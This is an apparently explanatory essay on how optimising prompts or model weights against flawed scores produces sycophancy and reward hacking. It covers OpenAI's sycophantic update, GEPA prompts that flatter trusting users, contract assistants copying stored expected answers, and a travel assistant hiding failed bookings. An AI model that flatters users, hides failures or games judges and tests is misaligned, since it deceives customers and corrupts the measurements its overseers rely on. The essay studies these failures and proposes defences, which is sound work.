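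The update combined several training changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the clicks, so this case is weaker evidence about their role than Meta's comparison of three weights.

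The tests before release had looked good. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the live A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. A model that had learned to please users would therefore be expected to pass them.

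OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new model, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised several changes:

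- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests of sycophancy to its release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and live experiments.
- It would give more weight to the impressions of staff who try out the model.
- It would sometimes let volunteers test a version before the general release.
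- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise addresses what went wrong most directly, because OpenAI already had a warning and let users' approval outweigh it. A sycophancy test would help with this failure, but the next one may involve something nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI published these plans a week after the release, too early to report whether they had worked.

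## Can prompt changes alone cause the same failure, and what limits it?

In the Meta and OpenAI cases, developers changed the model's weights, but tests with simulated users and LLM judges show that rewriting prompts alone can cause the same kind of failure. However, prompt search seems to exploit a flawed score less thoroughly than weight training does.

### Why prompt search might do less harm

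Training adjusts billions of model weights in many small steps, so it can pick up weak patterns such as the link between hearts and goodbyes. A prompt optimiser usually tests a few dozen texts and has to find a wording that makes a fixed model behave differently. The model also keeps its earlier safety training, so it may ignore an instruction to deceive customers.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested whether language models would rediscover regulatory loopholes that have since been closed. Reinforcement learning found about 61% of them, with a precision of 91%, although nobody had told the model to look for loopholes. It did better than search methods that used the same number of runs but didn't change the model's weights.

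This is only partly reassuring, because a method that finds fewer exploits may also find fewer real improvements. The comparison can also be reversed, as it was in GEPA's tests. A second model that can read what went wrong may find an exploit just as quickly.

### Why one sentence can be enough

Suppose many of the travel company's complaints come from customers who have just heard that their booking failed. An optimiser that reads these complaints could add "Do not mention technical errors" to the prompt, because talk of errors seems to upset people. Under weight training, the model has to produce a false confirmation by chance and be rewarded for it, usually many times. The optimiser can write the instruction in one step, and it applies to every conversation after the next release.

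*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with a calculation about five possible answers, in which the average true quality starts at 0.31. A restricted method stands in for prompt editing, and picking the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 answers stands in for a wider search. When the flawed score overrated two poor answers that the model rarely gave, the restricted method raised quality to 0.60. Under the wider search, quality rose to 0.68 and then fell to 0.10. But when the score overrated a worthless answer that the model already gave half the time, the restricted method lowered quality to 0.04.

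The calculation doesn't model real prompts, but it shows that a limited method protects only against exploits that are hard to reach. The travel assistant already writes "Your booking is confirmed" hundreds of times a day, so an exploit that uses this sentence is easy to reach.

### GEPA on three flawed rewards

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* reports the most direct test, which Biddulph and Carroll ran in 2025. They used GEPA to optimise prompts for three tasks with deliberately exploitable scoring, and also trained models' weights on the same tasks.

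| Task | What the flawed score rewards |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Simulated users asking about mistaken or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically in the past |
| Linking words in a chain, then criticising the result | Claiming that every link is sound, because an LLM grader reads the criticism |

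In all three tasks, GEPA produced prompts that made the model exploit the score often, and most of these prompts described the exploit in plain English. One prompt for the second task told the assistant to check its stored notes on the user, then debunk the suspicion if the user tended to consult professionals, or confirm it as "objectively true" if the user followed advice without checking it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier produced a similar pattern by training weights. Those models mentioned their exploits less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

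Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. The flawed score generally fell and true performance rose, so the prompts also contained useful advice. But in a few cases the remaining text still encouraged the exploit. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the assistant support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In the multiple-choice questions where the hint was a fake grading script, a prompt describing the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.

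A prompt also doesn't need to mention an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the criticism even before optimisation. If the travel assistant already glosses over failed bookings, an optimiser could preserve this behaviour without adding anything suspicious to the prompt.

In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as a model with retrained weights. Showing GEPA sample answers from such a model narrowed the gap. The scoring rewarded the exploit by design, so the experiment shows what GEPA does when deception is rewarded but doesn't measure how often that happens with real customers.

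### Prompts that please the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation in production, mostly for contract review. In one task, an LLM judge compared the assistant's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser made the assistant begin every explanation with a stock passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant was no better at identifying faulty clauses.

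In another case, some faulty contracts were mislabelled in the data as compliant. The assistant correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

In one failure, an optimiser was trying to bring a judge's scores closer to human ones. It replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained scores, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the original judge's scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser therefore selected the prompt with the placeholder, and a person noticed the problem later.

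These cases involve judges and labels, not users' reactions. They come from one author's account of internal systems that nobody else can inspect. Each task had 9 to 100 test cases, and the figures come from single runs.

### Feedback loops inside a conversation

A model can also learn to exploit a score by reading feedback in its context, even if its weights and system prompt stay the same. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

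In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 college application essays five times each. A second copy of the same model scored every draft and suggested changes. People with a background in the humanities scored the drafts separately, using the same criteria.

With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation criterion. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose towards the end. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

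The gap was statistically significant only when the writer and the judge had seen the same number of earlier drafts. Scores from a fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time also stayed close to the human scores. If an optimiser works in a long exchange with a judge, a fresh copy of the judge without that history should therefore do the final grading.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) showed models their reward after each attempt and had them reflect before trying again. In one example the researchers chose for illustration, GPT-4o mini found a new way to game the task after a single reflection. A study by Pan, Jones and colleagues, cited by Pan, He and colleagues, used feedback closer to users' reactions. A model revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated people, and the tweets became more toxic.

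These experiments show that the failure can happen without any change to the weights. They don't show how common it would be in a product like the travel assistant, because none of them optimised a prompt on real users' clicks.

### The pressure from picking the best

Choosing the top scorer among many prompts can favour prompts whose scores overstate their quality, even if the optimiser never reads a complaint. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The same mathematics applies roughly to choosing among n prompts.

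Rank all possible candidates by proxy score and let u be a candidate's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of n random candidates then has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its average position is n / (n + 1). If t(u) is the true quality of candidates at position u, the expected true quality of the winner is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ t(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Suppose a candidate's true quality equals its position, except that the top 5% score highly by hiding failures and have a true quality of zero. The formula then gives f(n) = n / (n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

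| Candidates (n) | Average position by proxy score | Chance that the winner hides failures | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

True quality peaks at four candidates, the point Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. With 20 candidates, the expected result is worse than picking a prompt at random. More test cases help when a prompt wins by luck, but they wouldn't help here because the deceptive prompts really do score highest.

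Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't imply that every flawed score eventually does harm.

An optimiser usually builds each prompt on an earlier high-scoring one, so its prompts aren't independent random draws. Once a prompt that hides failures scores well, prompts derived from it will probably hide them too, so a search may reach the deceptive prompts sooner than the table suggests.

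The effect of stronger optimisation pressure depends on how the score's error relates to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the score as the goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, much as in the regressional form described earlier.

They also construct a case where enormous errors occur occasionally, most often when the goal is low. Selecting for the metric then drives the goal to its minimum. Hiding booking failures is similar, since it gains the most approval from customers who have no ticket. The resemblance is loose because the metric in the proof can grow without limit, while approval cannot exceed 100%.

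### Three prompts for a failed booking

Suppose 10% of bookings fail because of an error in the airline's system, every customer rates the conversation, and 90% of those who believe they have a ticket give a thumbs-up. The company compares three prompts.

| After a failed booking, the assistant | Thumbs-up after a failure | Thumbs-up overall | Customers wrongly told they are booked |
|---|---|---|---|
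| admits the failure | 20% | 83% | 0% |
| hides the failure | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| admits the failure and offers an alternative | 50% | 86% | 0% |

The overall figure for the honest prompt in the top row is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%, and the other overall figures are calculated the same way. An optimiser that uses only reactions will choose the prompt that hides failures.

The company could instead ban false confirmations and choose the prompt with the highest approval rate, A, among those that comply. That is, it maximises A subject to F = 0, where F is the share of all conversations with a false confirmation. This selects the prompt that offers an alternative. Customer reactions are still useful because they show that customers prefer being offered an alternative over getting a bare admission, which the ban alone can't determine.

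### When a weighted sum fails

A developer might prefer to subtract a penalty from approval:

score = A − λF

With λ = 0.5, the prompt that hides failures scores 90 − 5 = 85 and the one that offers an alternative scores 86, so the penalty works. Any λ above 0.4 would do.

Now suppose the optimiser finds a more charming prompt that hides failures and gets a thumbs-up in 95% of all conversations. It has the highest score, 95 − 5 = 90, and the optimiser would reject it only if λ were above 0.9. If the airline then repairs its system so that only 2% of bookings fail, the prompt with the alternative has an approval rate of 89.2%, and λ has to be above 2.9. The threshold rises because the repair makes deception rarer and so shrinks the penalty, while the charming tone can still raise approval in any conversation.

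A weighted sum fails in this way when small gains in many conversations can outweigh serious harm in a few. The ban rules out the charming prompt however high its approval is. A weighted sum is better for preferences such as brevity, where some trade-off is reasonable.

A ban can also reject honest prompts. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest confirmations, almost every honest prompt will fail a test with 1,000 such confirmations. To avoid this, someone has to read the flagged conversations, or the company has to allow for the check's known error rate.

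The optimiser may also select a prompt that complies with the rule but still doesn't help the customer. For example, a prompt could make the assistant respond to a failed booking by asking whether the customer really wants to travel, which avoids a false confirmation. If 60% of these customers give a thumbs-up, the prompt's overall approval is 87%, higher than the helpful prompt's. Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed much the same behaviour when they filtered false confirmations out of their training data. A better rule would require the assistant to tell the customer clearly that there is no ticket.

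*Steering RL Training* reports that, when training model weights, penalties reduced reward hacking more than screening did at every level of monitor accuracy. But with inaccurate monitors, penalties did more damage to coding performance, and some models learned to exploit the monitor's flaws. These findings are about signals during training, so they don't show that a penalty is safer than refusing to release a prompt.

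### Verified outcomes

Checking the bookings database is better than counting clicks, but in the example that check alone wouldn't separate honesty from deception. The airline's error causes the failures, so 90% of the original bookings succeed under all three prompts. If half of the affected customers accept an alternative, 95% of customers will have a ticket under the prompt that offers one, while the other two prompts will both stay at 90%. To distinguish those two, the company has to compare the booking record with what the assistant told the customer.

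The records can be wrong too, as the deleted tax rules show. In Wahi's early tests, the contract assistants could also open stored results from previous runs. They copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. One case mistakenly expected the assistant to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No genuine analysis would produce that answer, so a pass showed that something was wrong. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test set.

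### Hard constraints

Wahi's system also runs automatic checks on every proposed edit. They limit the number of changes and examples, look for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirm that the output will still have the right format. An LLM reviewer grades the edits that pass, but it can't overturn a rejection.

Over about 50 rounds, the checks and retests stopped 13 changes. In six of these, the pass rate fell after the edit, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, although the LLM reviewer had approved all six. The count doesn't show how many harmful edits got through.

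A text check catches only the wordings its author thought of. If the travel company bans "do not mention errors", an optimiser can write "keep the conversation focused on good news" instead. A safer check is to make the booking tool fail on purpose in a few hundred replays and see what the assistant tells the customer.

### Delayed measures

A customer who believes a false confirmation will learn that it was false at the airport at the latest. If the company asks for a rating after the travel date and only 5% of the deceived customers still approve, the approval rate for the prompt that hides failures falls from 90% to 81.5%. That is the lowest of the three if the other ratings stay the same.

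The studies above don't test delayed ratings, so the case for them rests mainly on this reasoning. The rated Claude conversations described earlier give some indirect support, because ratings were low where users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice.

If the company waits until after the trip to ask for a rating, it may already have replaced the prompt, because some customers book months ahead. A cancelled train or a bad hotel can also affect the rating, and many customers won't answer. Counting how many people write again within a day about a missing ticket would be quicker, but it would miss those who haven't noticed that the ticket is missing.

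### Metrics the optimiser never sees

Wahi hides some test cases from the models that write and review edits, and records only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim about new cases. But the 10.5-point gain on the hidden cases amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

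Hidden cases can reveal that a prompt is overfitted to the visible ones. They don't reveal that it exploits the judge if the same judge grades both, because an explanation full of terms that raise the judge's scores will probably score well on new cases too. A hidden metric should therefore measure something different, such as whether staff members think the assistant told the truth. Like a held-out set, that metric stops being an independent check if the company keeps changing the prompt until the score looks good.

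### Human review of each edit

Prompts are readable, so someone at the travel company can delete "Do not mention technical errors" before it affects a customer. Biddulph and Carroll also remove text that doesn't contribute to the score, which makes the rest of a long prompt easier to inspect.

Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. This question exposes memorised details, but the rule about technical errors would pass because it is general. The reviewer should also ask what the assistant will tell a customer when something goes wrong.

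Even a careful reader can miss harmful wording that looks harmless, such as the jargon that led to pseudoscience in GEPA's prompts. The developer therefore also has to test each edit, ideally with and without each suspicious sentence.

### Limits on the number of candidates

Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop. Their program, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate the n at which true quality peaks. The travel company could do something similar by checking real outcomes for the best of the first 5, 10 and 20 prompts, and stopping when those outcomes get worse.

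They also test a softer rule that picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In an artificial test where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers by its own scoring, the softer rule improved true quality by about 10% compared with always picking the top-scoring answer, once there were around 50 candidates. These experiments used small models and chose between answers, not prompts.

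Capping the number of candidates doesn't help if the first one already tells the assistant to keep quiet about errors. Limiting the size of an edit can also fail, because a few words can change behaviour a great deal and many small edits add up. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that limiting how far the model's answers may shift bounds how much the score's error can grow, but limiting the number of edited words does not.

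A short search may also fail to fix a bad starting prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started with a defective prompt for school mathematics problems and lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. A method that sometimes restarted from a random point reached 87.57%. A strict cap could rule out such restarts, so the travel company would do better to search widely and reject any prompt that misleads customers about failed bookings.
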